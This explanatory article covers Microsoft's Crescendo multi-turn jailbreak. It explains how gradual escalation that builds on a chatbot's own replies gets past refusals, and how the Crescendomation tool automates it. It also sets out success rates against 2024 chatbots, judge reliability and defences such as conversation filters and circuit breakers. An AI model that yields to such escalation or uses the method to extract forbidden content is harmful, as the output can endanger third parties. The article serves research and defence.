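# Crescendo, Microsoft's 2024 multi-turn jailbreak of major chatbots

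## What Microsoft disclosed in April 2024 and how it was received

Crescendo is a technique for leading an AI chatbot, over several messages, to write something it refuses to write when asked directly. Microsoft researchers Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan made it public on 2 April 2024 in the paper *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They tried it on the best-known chatbots at the time, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA-2, and got each of them to carry out most of the forbidden tasks on their list. They also built Crescendomation, a tool that automates the attack by using one language model to conduct the conversation with another.

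### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The training text includes chemistry, crime reports and propaganda, and after this first stage the model will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The company that runs the chatbot usually adds standing instructions on how to behave, which the model receives before the user's first message. Many companies also run a content filter, a separate system that checks the user's messages, the model's replies or both, and can block them.

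Safety training does not delete what a model learned earlier. The model can still produce a slur or a dangerous recipe, but the training makes this unlikely. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to produce such output anyway. Russinovich and colleagues describe these attacks as attempts to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. The results vary greatly in seriousness. In its security blog post of 11 April 2024, Microsoft gave the examples of a chatbot that talks like a pirate and one that gives detailed instructions for a crime.

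Most jailbreaks known before 2024 were single-turn attacks. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a single-turn attack puts everything into one message. The most famous, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, is a block of instructions telling the model to drop its rules. Some attackers encoded the request in a format that safety training had not covered. Others told the model to begin its answer by agreeing enthusiastically, which made its training to be helpful conflict with its training to refuse. Researchers with access to a model's internals could also compute a string of characters that made the model comply when added to a forbidden request.

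These messages are conspicuous because they contain the forbidden request itself, a strange string, or a well-known script. Once a developer has seen one, a filter can look for others like it. Russinovich and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of the older attacks. They cite surveys of jailbreaks that users had posted online, which partly support this view, since developers had already blocked most of the scripts, though some still worked.

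### What Crescendo does differently

Crescendo is a multi-turn attack, spread over several messages in one conversation. The user starts with a general, innocuous question about the subject, then asks the model to expand on part of its reply, rewrite it in another form or sharpen it, continuing in small steps until the model has written the text it would have refused at the start. Each request refers to what the model has just written and avoids naming the goal, so the harmful material accumulates in the model's replies while the user's messages remain bland. A filter that checks one message at a time therefore has little to flag. The attack usually takes fewer than ten turns, according to the paper.

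Microsoft's researchers attribute the attack's success to two tendencies of language models: they continue patterns, and they give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. The researchers also compare the attack with the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, an article for the magazine of the computing association USENIX, extend the effect to "people (and apparently LLMs)". The comparison describes how the conversation proceeds better than it explains why the attack works. Psychologists often explain the human effect by a person's wish to stay consistent with an earlier choice, while the researchers' explanation for models requires only a tendency to continue the text at hand.

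### Versions of the paper

Russinovich and colleagues posted the first version of the Crescendo paper on the preprint server arXiv on 2 April 2024, and Microsoft's blog post followed on 11 April. The researchers revised the preprint on 24 September 2024 and 26 February 2025. The USENIX Security Symposium, one of the main academic conferences on computer security, accepted the paper after peer review and published it in its proceedings in August 2025 (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2025).

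Anyone quoting a result from the paper needs to know which version it comes from, because the first version reported fewer tests. That version could not have included LLaMA-3, which Meta released later in April 2024, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June. The final abstract lists LLaMA-3 among the systems tested and reports a comparison with rival jailbreaks on part of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The press reports and company responses of April 2024 concern the first version.

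### What the vendors knew, and when

According to the Crescendo paper's ethical statement, the researchers reported the jailbreak to every affected organisation (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft itself) before submitting their work. They sent worked examples and the automated tool, offered to help with fixes, and confirmed that the messages had arrived, in some cases by contacting several people at one company. No company complained or asked for more time. One unnamed organisation worked with the researchers to close gaps in its filters.

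How much warning the companies had is less clear. The ethical statement mentions a three-month period and ties it to the submission of the paper. Russinovich and Salem wrote in July 2025 that they notified the companies three months before publication. If publication means the preprint of 2 April 2024, the notices went out around the beginning of January. If Russinovich and Salem were counting back from the submission to the 2025 conference, the period could have begun later, possibly after the preprint was public. They compare their conduct to a textbook case in which the finder of a flaw tells the companies and publishes nothing for three months, which favours the January date. But neither text gives the date of any notice.

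Microsoft wrote on 11 April 2024 that it had "quickly" shared its technical findings with other vendors, and SC Media reported the notification that same month in *Microsoft's 'AI Watchdog' defends against new LLM jailbreak method*. The other companies therefore knew by the second week of April. The claim that they were told three months before the public comes only from the paper's authors.

The companies disclosed little about their response. Microsoft wrote that the vendors it had contacted were aware of the attack's potential impact and were working to protect their own platforms, but it did not say what each vendor had done. It reported software updates to its own products, including its Copilot assistants. SC Media's report included no comment from OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic.

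### How serious Microsoft thought it was

In the April post, Microsoft called the discovery surprising but said that Crescendo, which defeated the rules on what a model may write, did not directly threaten other users' privacy or the security of the system that ran the chatbot. Russinovich took the same view of a later jailbreak, Skeleton Key, in a passage in Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024), saying that such an attack does not by itself expose another user's data or give the attacker control of the system.

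Microsoft (2024) made this a general rule in a post on 4 June, saying that a jailbreak's severity rating should depend only on its consequences. Harmful text that only the person who asked for it can see is a limited incident. The same jailbreak is more serious if the system can take automated actions or if other people will see the output.

For a chatbot that only writes text, the distinction between content rules and system security is sound, and it corrects the impression that a jailbreak breaches the system. But it reflects how a security department assesses harm, looking first at users and systems, whereas a recipe for a poison endangers other people. Microsoft's June post lists actionable instructions for dangerous or criminal activity among the possible harms, so the company had not overlooked them, but its April reassurance does not cover them. That reassurance also does not apply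 unchanged to AI agents, which can send messages, run code or spend money, because Microsoft's own rule would rate the same jailbreak higher in those systems.

### Whether to publish an attack and a tool that runs it

The objection to publishing Crescendo is that it requires only patience and ordinary language, not programming or access to a model's internals, so describing it comes close to giving instructions. Crescendomation removes even the need for patience. Microsoft wrote in June 2024 that its filters now dealt with its own demonstration case, while the models remained susceptible. A company can add filters to a chatbot it runs, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of a model such as LLaMA-2. SC Media mentioned a report by the security firm Abnormal Security that jailbreak prompts were popular on criminal forums.

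Russinovich and colleagues answer that developers had concentrated on single-turn attacks and neglected simpler methods that any user could stumble on. They say publication would draw attention to the gap, and the tool would let developers test new models, find quick fixes and improve later versions. On the same day, Anthropic published a jailbreak of its own, which fills a single very long message with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company reports that it briefed other developers in advance and explains why it published. It wanted more researchers to work on a fix and developers to make a habit of being open about such flaws. It thought the method was so simple that others would soon find it, if they had not already. It also judged that the models of the time did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, so the time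 to learn how to stop jailbreaks was before more dangerous models arrived.

The argument from simplicity applies even more strongly to Crescendo. Cisco's security researchers remarked in *AI Cyber Threat Intelligence Roundup April 2024* (2024) that both researchers and ordinary users had been escalating gradually since language models first appeared, so publishing the technique revealed little. The argument is weaker for the tool, because a person who finds the technique by accident cannot repeat it hundreds of times in an afternoon, as automation allows. But developers need that volume more than most attackers do, because measuring how often a model gives way takes hundreds of conversations, while obtaining one forbidden text takes only one successful conversation. For the models of 2024, the case for publishing seems stronger than the case against, though neither Microsoft nor Anthropic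 estimated how much misuse might follow. Anthropic's last reason holds only as long as its premise does, so it needs to be reconsidered for each more capable model.

### The press and other researchers

News coverage drew more on Microsoft's blog post than on the paper, so it focused largely on defence. SC Media's headline featured Microsoft's new detection system, and its article described the attack correctly. The perfect scores it highlighted came from some of the easiest tasks on the list, such as election misinformation and profane rants. Microsoft had divided attacks into malicious prompts, which the user types, and poisoned content, which a third party hides in a document. It had presented Crescendo as one new family of malicious prompt, but Neowin's *Microsoft offers more details on how it is fighting against attacks* treated "Crescendo" as another name for malicious prompts in general,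 which would make DAN a Crescendo attack too.

Security researchers were interested in Crescendo but less impressed by its novelty. Russinovich and colleagues call it a new class of jailbreak and the first multi-turn one to use no adversarial text. Cisco pointed to a similar attack it had covered a month earlier, the Contextual Interaction Attack, which also works through several rounds of harmless-looking questions. The Crescendo paper cites that work, and its final version tests the two attacks alongside each other. SpecterOps' *This One Weird Trick* (September 2025) calls Crescendo a "very interesting variation" of the multi-message jailbreak, distinguished by its use of the model's own output. That seems about right, since multi-turn attacks existed before April 2024. Russinovich and colleagues isolated one effective form, named it, measured it across several companies' models and automated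 it.

Cisco also expected the most reliable protection to come from analysing the sequence of messages and filtering the model's output, because a Crescendo attack contains no single malicious message to catch.

### From attack to standard test

Crescendo's most lasting use has been as a testing tool. On 22 February 2024, about six weeks before the paper, Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, which is free software for red teaming, or testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Microsoft later added Crescendomation to it. Lundeen (2024), in a December post for the PyRIT project, writes that the August release already included Crescendo and other automated attacks, but that each came from a different contributor and followed its own conventions. The project then gave the attacks a common structure, in which a tester specifies the system under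 attack, the model that carries out the attack and the method of scoring the result. Testers can now replace Crescendo with another multi-turn attack without changing the rest of the test, which makes it much easier to compare attacks.

The attack spread from the toolkit to commercial products. Microsoft (2025) announced an expanded testing service for its cloud customers that November, built on PyRIT and offering more than twenty attack strategies. The service's documentation, *AI Red Teaming Agent*, lists Crescendo among them. Other firms have written their own versions. *Why AI red teaming is broken (and how we fixed it)* explains that LangWatch built Crescendo into Scenario, its open-source tool for testing AI agents. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts multi-turn dialogue among PyRIT's strengths but finds it weaker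 at tracking an agent's internal state and analysing behaviour over long periods.

Microsoft's product documentation defines Crescendo more broadly than the 2024 paper does. In the paper, Crescendo escalates gradually and also builds on the model's own replies. The documentation mentions only the escalation, describing prompts that grow riskier over successive turns. Under that definition, a tester could write every message before seeing any replies, so two developers who both report a "Crescendo" result may have run rather different tests.

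## The tests on the chatbots of 2024

Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand to see whether it worked. They then used Crescendomation to repeat the attack enough times to measure how often it succeeded. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

### Seven systems, tested by hand

The manual test covered ChatGPT running GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 3, and the largest chat versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3. The researchers tried ten tasks on each of these seven systems, with at most four attempts per task. When a chatbot refused, they usually edited the refused message and sent it again, so a single attempt could include several refusals.

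The researchers succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of system and task. The exception was Gemini Ultra, which never produced the recipe for methamphetamine. In two of the 69 cases, both on Gemini Pro, the model wrote the text but an output filter blocked it. The researchers confirmed those two by repeating the test through Google's API, without the filter. Ordinary Gemini users would have encountered the filter, so 67 is a fairer count for the products as sold. The paper's text also lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the systems tested, but the results table has no row for it.

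The successful jailbreaks differ greatly in seriousness. One task asked for a story in which a man cuts another with a knife during a fight, a scene that any crime novel might contain. Another asked for a rant about inflation full of swearing. The most serious tasks asked for a manual for making a petrol bomb, a white nationalist manifesto with a call to action, and the drug recipe, which six of the seven systems wrote. A tick in the table for that task shows that the chatbot wrote a recipe, but doesn't show that the recipe works.

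Jailbreak studies often include requests that hardly need a jailbreak. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft examined an earlier survey whose 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of those requests succeeded with no jailbreak. Crescendo's list is stricter, but some of its tasks also needed little or no jailbreaking. The later automated tests covered fifteen tasks on five models, and in 13 of the 75 combinations of task and model, the fastest successful run took only one turn. Nine of those 13 were misinformation tasks. A run that succeeds on its first message has not escalated, so it is little evidence of how well a multi-turn attack works.

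### The automated comparison

Crescendomation gives its attacking model the forbidden task and a description of the technique. The model writes a message, reads the target's reply and uses it to write the next message. A judge model scores each reply and passes the score to the attacker. If the target refuses, the tool removes the refused message from the conversation and tries another. GPT-4 served as both attacker and judge, and in half of the main comparison it was also the target.

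For that comparison, the researchers took 50 tasks from AdvBench and ran the attack ten times on each, with up to ten turns per run. A run counted as a success if the judge accepted any reply in it. The average success rate is the share of all 500 runs that succeeded. The any-attempt success rate, which the paper calls binary, is the share of the 50 tasks with at least one successful run.

The researchers compared Crescendo with four other jailbreaks: Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking, the Contextual Interaction Attack, PAIR and Chain of Attack. PAIR uses a language model to keep rewriting a single message until it works. Chain of Attack spreads the attack over several turns.

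| Method | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, any attempt | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

Crescendo led on both models and both measures. On GPT-4, the only task it never achieved was writing a guide to manipulating someone into suicide, and none of the other automated methods achieved it either.

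The paper's abstract gives Crescendo's lead on GPT-4 as "29-61% higher performance". Crescendo's average was 56.2%, which was 16.2 percentage points above that of PAIR, the best of its rivals, and 34.2 points above that of Chain of Attack, the weakest. Dividing those gaps by Crescendo's own average gives 29% and 61%. That is an odd base, because "higher" normally means relative to the lower figure, which would make the lead about 40% to 155%. The published range therefore overstates the gap if read as percentage points and understates it if read as an ordinary relative gain. On Gemini Pro, the published 49–71% corresponds to 40.2 to 58.6 points.

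### Ten tries at tasks of unequal difficulty

The two success rates can differ widely, and comparing them helps show whether some tasks were harder for an attack than others. If every task were equally hard and every try independent, an attack that succeeds with probability p on one try would succeed at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. For Crescendo on GPT-4, p is 0.562 and the formula gives 99.97%, close to the observed 98%. For PAIR, p is 0.40 and the formula gives 99.4%, but the observed rate was 76%.

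PAIR's shortfall arises because the tasks were not equally hard for it. If one task always succeeds and another never does, the average rate is 50%, and the formula predicts a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten tries, but the any-attempt rate stays at 50% regardless of the number of tries. PAIR's results partly fit this pattern, since it achieved 38 of the 50 tasks at least once and failed all ten tries on the other twelve. Tries that tend to fail together because they share material could produce a similar pattern. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same effect in a large set of jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. On any single request, the chance that every try failed shrank exponentially with the number of tries. Across the whole set, it usually shrank much more slowly because a few requests had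 tiny chances of success.

Crescendo's average therefore understates one of its advantages over PAIR, that it succeeded at least once on almost every task. The choice of measure can also change how methods rank. On GPT-4, PAIR beat many-shot jailbreaking on average, 40% to 37%, but lost to it on the any-attempt rate, 76% to 86%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal on a later model, where an attack that trailed another on single tries had overtaken it by the fifteenth try.

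The 100% reported for Gemini Pro means that each of the 50 tasks succeeded at least once in ten runs. About 87 of the 500 runs still failed. The paper also gives 100% figures for single tasks on which all ten runs succeeded, such as writing an article from the viewpoint of someone in denial about self-harm. The share of tasks that succeed at least once is the relevant measure for an attacker who can retry freely, but it is a much poorer guide to the chance that a given conversation will end in forbidden text.

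Any-attempt rates also rise through repetition alone. Chouldechova's team gave a small LLaMA-2 model the 160 requests from the earlier survey 50 times each, without any jailbreak, under a setting that made its replies more varied. At least one reply counted as a success on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the survey had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a new attack should have to beat plain repetition. The Crescendo comparison has no such baseline, so it is unclear how much repetition raised its any-attempt rates. Ten tries inflate those rates less than 50 do, and repetition could not have produced Crescendo's high average.

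### Where the tool failed

On 100 tasks drawn at random from HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests, Crescendomation had an average success rate of 63.2% against GPT-4 and achieved 91 of the tasks at least once in ten tries. Many-shot jailbreaking averaged 38.9% and achieved 70. If all the tasks had been equally hard, a 63.2% success rate would have led to success on nearly all of them within ten tries, so the nine that Crescendomation failed were much harder than the rest. The researchers then achieved all nine by hand.

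LLaMA-2 showed the clearest resistance. On the researchers' own list of fifteen tasks, Crescendomation never got the version with 70 billion parameters (the numerical values a model acquires in training) to produce the white nationalist manifesto or a sexually explicit scene. The version with 7 billion resisted the same two tasks and behaved much like the larger one on the others, which the researchers had not expected. They write that the manual attack succeeded against the larger model on both tasks. Their table of manual results confirms this for the manifesto but has no column for the explicit scene.

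### What the earlier messages contribute

To find out why gradual escalation works, the researchers analyzed a short, harmless example on LLaMA-2 70b, whose internal probabilities they could read. They tried to get the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked for a short history of English profanity, the second for a history of the particular word, and the third for a paragraph using "it". The researchers had noticed that the model tended to begin with "Sure" when it was about to comply and with "I", as in "I cannot", when it was about to refuse, so they used the probability of each opening to measure compliance or refusal.

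The opening question, which asked for nothing objectionable, raised the chance of compliance with the second message from 36.2% to 99.99%. The third message succeeded 99.9% of the time after both earlier messages, but only 17.3% of the time when the researchers left out the first.

The researchers then replaced "it" in the last message with the word itself, leaving the first two messages unchanged, and compliance fell below 1%. Russinovich and Salem attribute Crescendo's success to the cumulative effect of the conversation, and some of the evidence supports them. When the researchers fed the model's previous reply back to it one sentence at a time, the probability of compliance generally rose, and it still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence. But the earlier conversation was the same whether or not the last message named the word, so the accumulated context alone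 was not enough to make the model comply. The final request also had to refer to the model's own text without stating the goal.

In another test, the researchers took messages that had succeeded against one model and replayed them unchanged against GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, even though some referred to replies the new target had never given. Political misinformation still succeeded at least 90% of the time, but success rates for the manifesto and the explicit scene fell to nearly zero. Success on the better-guarded tasks evidently depended on each message responding to what the target had actually written.

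The swear-word experiment tested one model on one task, with one chain of three messages. The same proportions may not hold for a drug recipe, where safety training is presumably stronger, or for models trained in other ways. None of the combinations tested began with an unrelated question, so the results do not separate the effect of the topic from that of having any friendly exchange first. The measure is also indirect, because a reply that opens with "Sure" may still fail to do the task. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), shows how misleading such word-based tests can be. For attacks written in languages that are scarce in training data, matching keywords gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge model with stricter instructions gave 2.7%. For a task as simple as using one word, though, the opening is probably a fair guide, and the jump from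 36.2% to 99.99% is too large for a slightly noisy measure to explain.

### How reliable the judge was

All the automated success rates depend on GPT-4's verdicts. Russinovich and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes recognized that a reply had done the task but still marked the attempt a failure because the reply broke safety rules. They added a second GPT-4 judge to check the first one's explanation and overturn such verdicts. This mainly restores successes that the first judge missed, so it tends to raise the rates. The researchers say the second judge made far fewer errors, but they give no figure. They relied on their own reading of the highest-scoring results to catch false successes.

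False successes matter because the tool gives the judge many chances to accept a failed reply by mistake. If, for illustration, a judge wrongly accepted 2% of failed replies, and its errors were independent, a run of ten failed replies would count as a success 18% of the time. Over ten such runs, the chance of at least one false success would be 87%. The early replies in a Crescendo conversation are often so plainly harmless that no judge would mistake them for successes. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of four judge models against more than 6,000 human labels, found that attacks which generate many candidates do score higher because of such errors. The judges did little better than chance. The human labels covered only replies that another judge had already accepted, which removed the easy refusals, and the audit did not include Crescendo, so its results cannot be applied directly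 to GPT-4's verdicts in 2024. If the researchers who checked the top results read the best reply for every task, the any-attempt rates are fairly safe from this problem. The averages are less safe because nobody read all the runs.

There is more direct evidence that replies to Crescendo are hard to judge. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to several jailbreaks, including Crescendo, leaving out open refusals. By their human labels, only 73 replies showed an understanding of the request and answered it completely. One widely used judging method accepted about 305, which would have raised the success rate from 22% to 92%. Another, StrongREJECT, missed roughly three quarters of the real successes. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran StrongREJECT's instructions on a different language model, and its accuracy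 on the same replies rose from 81% to 93%. Published instructions alone are therefore not enough to reproduce a judge's verdicts, which also depend on the model used.

Russinovich and colleagues also ran the replies through two commercial content filters, Google's Perspective and Microsoft's Azure filter. These detect offensive or dangerous language rather than whether the model did the task, so their results could differ from the judge's. The Azure filter gave LLaMA-2's output on the manifesto task its maximum score of 7 for violence, although the judge scored the model's success at zero. The judge gave GPT-4's article calling climate change a hoax 100 out of 100, but the Azure filter detected nothing in it.

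Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's mistakes run in different directions for the two systems, the measured success rates can be 60% and 46%. A 14-point error would not erase the 26-point gap between Crescendo's averages on Gemini Pro and GPT-4, but it is a reason to ignore small differences in the Crescendo paper's charts.

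### Small samples and unequal effort

With 50 tasks, the difference between 98% and 100% is a single task. Even if the 50 were a random sample of harmful requests, success on all of them would be compatible with a true success rate of about 94%, counting a task as a success if any attempt works. The researchers kept some sets small to control costs. They compared five models on only twelve tasks, which GPT-4 had picked as the most severe in AdvBench. The attack succeeded on each of the twelve in at least two runs out of ten.

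The competing methods also differed in how much a single try involved. A Crescendo run could contain ten turns and several retreats after refusals, while a many-shot jailbreaking try was one very long message. The researchers used Chain of Attack as supplied, with its own parallel runs, which is presumably why its two rates are identical. Anthropic had published no code for many-shot jailbreaking, so the researchers rebuilt it with examples from another dataset and used 100 examples instead of the recommended 128. The table therefore gives results for this reconstruction, and Anthropic's original might have done better.

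In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter by running five multi-turn attacks under common conditions. Chain of Attack scored 92.5% on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with its makers' chosen budget and judge. It scored 80.5% under a tighter limit on turns and retries, and 49.1% with the original budget but three judges required to agree. A published success rate therefore depends on the search budget and the judge as well as the method. Crescendo's own rate changed much less, rising by 5 points under the tighter limit and falling by 9 under the three judges, so its lead in 2024 was probably due partly to the method itself.

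## Defences that read one message and defences that read the conversation

Microsoft's standard filter missed Crescendo because it checked messages one at a time, and each message was bland. In its April 2024 post, Microsoft explained that keyword searches did not help, and that the model gets no obvious warning either, because each request goes only slightly beyond what the model has just written.

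### Microsoft's repairs to Copilot

Microsoft added two layers of protection. One extended the input filter to check the whole preceding conversation as well as the newest message. The company wrote that passing this longer text to its existing detectors, without improving them, had "significantly reduced the efficacy" of Crescendo. Its post gives no success rate from before or after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how much the longer context helped. It also gives no count of the legitimate conversations that the filter blocked by mistake. The post does give a figure for another defence, Spotlighting, which marks outside documents so that a model can tell them apart from instructions. Spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks hidden in documents from more than 20% to a level too low to detect.

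The other layer, AI Watchdog, is a separate model trained on examples of attacks. It checks the user's messages and the chatbot's output. Microsoft kept it separate so that malicious instructions to the chatbot would not influence it. Crescendo contains no such instructions, but separation should still help, because the watchdog only has to classify the conversation, not continue it as the chatbot does.

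Microsoft put little emphasis on this problem in its later publicity. In December 2024 it published Ho's *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, an account of its defences that describes Prompt Shields, a model that detects and blocks malicious prompts, but does not mention Crescendo or multi-turn attacks. In it, a Microsoft product manager explains that prompt attacks work because language models cannot distinguish a user's instructions from the material they are working on. This explains why a command hidden in an email can work, but not why Crescendo does, since the user makes every request openly.

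### Reminding the model of its rules

Russinovich and colleagues tested two defences from other researchers, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization. Both wrap each user message in a template that tells the model to stay within its rules. Self-Reminder's template includes a question about whether the reply is accurate, respects privacy and avoids harm. Goal Prioritization also makes the model write out its thoughts before it answers, which lengthens the conversation considerably.

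On GPT-4, both defences reduced Crescendo's success on some of the harder tasks, such as the recipe for botulinum toxin and the sexually explicit scene. They made little difference to election misinformation, climate denial or the story about a stabbing. Raising the attacker's limits on turns and retries from 10 to 20 restored some of that success, and the methamphetamine recipe task then succeeded against Self-Reminder. The results were probably uneven because a reminder reinforces reluctance the model already has. GPT-4 showed little reluctance to write political misinformation.

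Reminders can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) adapted Self-Reminder for conversations and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. The adapted reminder cut Crescendo's success rate from 74.2% to 25.8%, a larger effect than the 2024 results would suggest. But the model also fully complied with fewer harmless requests on sensitive subjects, 61.1% instead of 93.0%.

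### Did any multi-turn defence exist in 2025?

In July 2025, Russinovich and Salem wrote that, to their knowledge, output filters were the only defences against multi-turn jailbreaks. Read literally, this contradicts Microsoft's 2024 post. AI Watchdog partly fits the exception because it checks the chatbot's output, but the filter that reads the whole conversation works on the input, and Microsoft built it to counter Crescendo.

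The conflict mostly disappears if a "defence" has to stop the attack or make the model itself resistant. Microsoft claimed only that its filter made Crescendo less effective, and it wrote in June 2024 that the underlying models remained susceptible. Even so, the 2025 statement was too sweeping. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, 2025) cites two defences that other researchers had designed for multi-turn attacks. One, a neural barrier filter, tracks whether a conversation is drifting out of a region it has learned to treat as safe. In tests by Miah and colleagues, it lowered Crescendo's success rate only from 74.2% to 60.0%.

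### Why circuit breakers failed to stop it

Circuit breakers looked more promising because they respond to what the model is writing rather than to the user's wording. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. To install circuit breakers, developers retrain the model on harmful exchanges until its representations of them no longer resemble the original model's. The training penalty is max(0, cos θ), where θ is the angle between the old and new representations, so it falls to zero once they are at right angles. Developers also train the model on ordinary exchanges to keep the rest of its behaviour intact. When the retrained model begins a harmful reply, its processing breaks down and it may produce gibberish.

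Bullwinkel and colleagues used PyRIT, Microsoft's testing toolkit, to run Crescendo against Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breakers. They ran 20 attacks on each version for each of ten forbidden tasks. The average success rate was 64.2% against the original model and 54.2% against the protected one. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks not included in the model's training. The two studies used different attacks and success criteria, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

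The ten-point improvement is uncertain. Some of the 20 runs per task evidently were not counted, since a reported rate of 7.1% corresponds to one success in 14. Even with all 200 runs per model, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly ten points either way, so the result is barely distinguishable from no improvement. Results also varied widely by task. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for the petrol-bomb manual but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for instructions for converting a firearm. The firearm figures are consistent with 9 successes in 17 runs and 10 in 16, so the increase may reflect only one more success.

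To find out why the protection failed, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal representations as input. Using 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single exchanges, they trained the probes to label each fragment of a reply as harmless or harmful. The probes were right more than 99% of the time on fragments held back from training. The paper describes splitting individual fragments at random, so pieces of the same reply could have appeared in both training and testing, which would inflate that score.

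The researchers then took five Crescendo conversations that had succeeded against the protected model. They kept the final reply fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received with it. As they included more turns, the probes labelled a smaller share of the reply harmful. Most of the drop usually came with the first added turn, except in the firearm conversation. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the forbidden text, the share labelled harmful rose again.

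This may explain why circuit breakers miss the attack. They disrupt processing that resembles a harmful single-turn exchange, but after a Crescendo conversation the model represents the same harmful reply more like a harmless one. The finding fits the 2024 LLaMA-2 experiment, in which earlier messages made the model far more likely to comply.

Another test qualifies the 2024 explanation that models give extra weight to text they have written. The researchers put the entire earlier conversation into a single user message, so that nothing marked the replies as the model's own, and the probes' results hardly changed. When they hid the earlier replies, the harmful share rose in some conversations, including the one about methamphetamine, but changed much less in others. The content of the earlier text seems to matter more than who wrote it.

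The probes may also have picked up something other than harmfulness. They were trained only on single exchanges, and the researchers acknowledge that some other difference between those exchanges and the Crescendo conversations could have affected the result. The researchers examined only five conversations closely, all on one small model and its protected version. All five attacks succeeded, so there was no comparison with conversations in which the circuit breakers worked.

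### What the other vendors' safeguards cover

Bullwinkel and colleagues left Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a leading defence, for future work. These are content filters whose training examples come from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to MediaPost, they cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts against a version of Claude from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's tests. Both figures cover the whole set of attempts, so they do not show how the classifiers handled gradual escalation.

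*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on Anthropic's successor system, explains that the original output classifier examined outputs in isolation. This is a weakness against multi-turn attacks. The new system has an "exchange classifier" that judges each reply in the context of the conversation. Running it on everything would take too much computation, so a lightweight probe of Claude's internal activity screens all traffic first and passes on only suspicious exchanges. Anthropic reports that the new system adds about 1% to computation and refuses far fewer requests than the old one.

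Microsoft presented its conversation filter as a repair for Crescendo. Anthropic's system has a broader target, universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on many different forbidden requests. In its conclusion, *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the exchange classifier as a defence against obfuscation attacks, in which harmful output is disguised to look innocent by itself. An exchange classifier should also help against Crescendo, but a good overall result would not prove that it does. The Llama-3 study also gives reason to question the lightweight first stage, because a probe trained mainly on single exchanges could miss a harmful reply at the end of a long conversation. The risk depends largely on whether Anthropic trained its probe on such conversations.

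In a 2025 document quoted in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for biology, with a fast first-stage classifier that determines whether content concerns that subject. Such a filter could catch the toxin recipe on Microsoft's task list, but not the manifesto or the election misinformation. The quoted description does not specify how much of a conversation the classifier reads.

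Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard are guard models that other developers can download and use as content filters. Both classify text against a list of harm categories, and neither is specific to Crescendo. In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied ShieldGemma to three collections of multi-turn conversations, one exchange at a time. It flagged only 8.7% to 13.5% of the conversations labelled as violations or attacks. Llama Guard 3, which Miah and colleagues adapted to multi-turn use, reduced Crescendo's success rate from 74.2% to 49.1%. These results may not apply to the filters that Google and Meta run on their own chatbots.

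### Training a model to track the conversation

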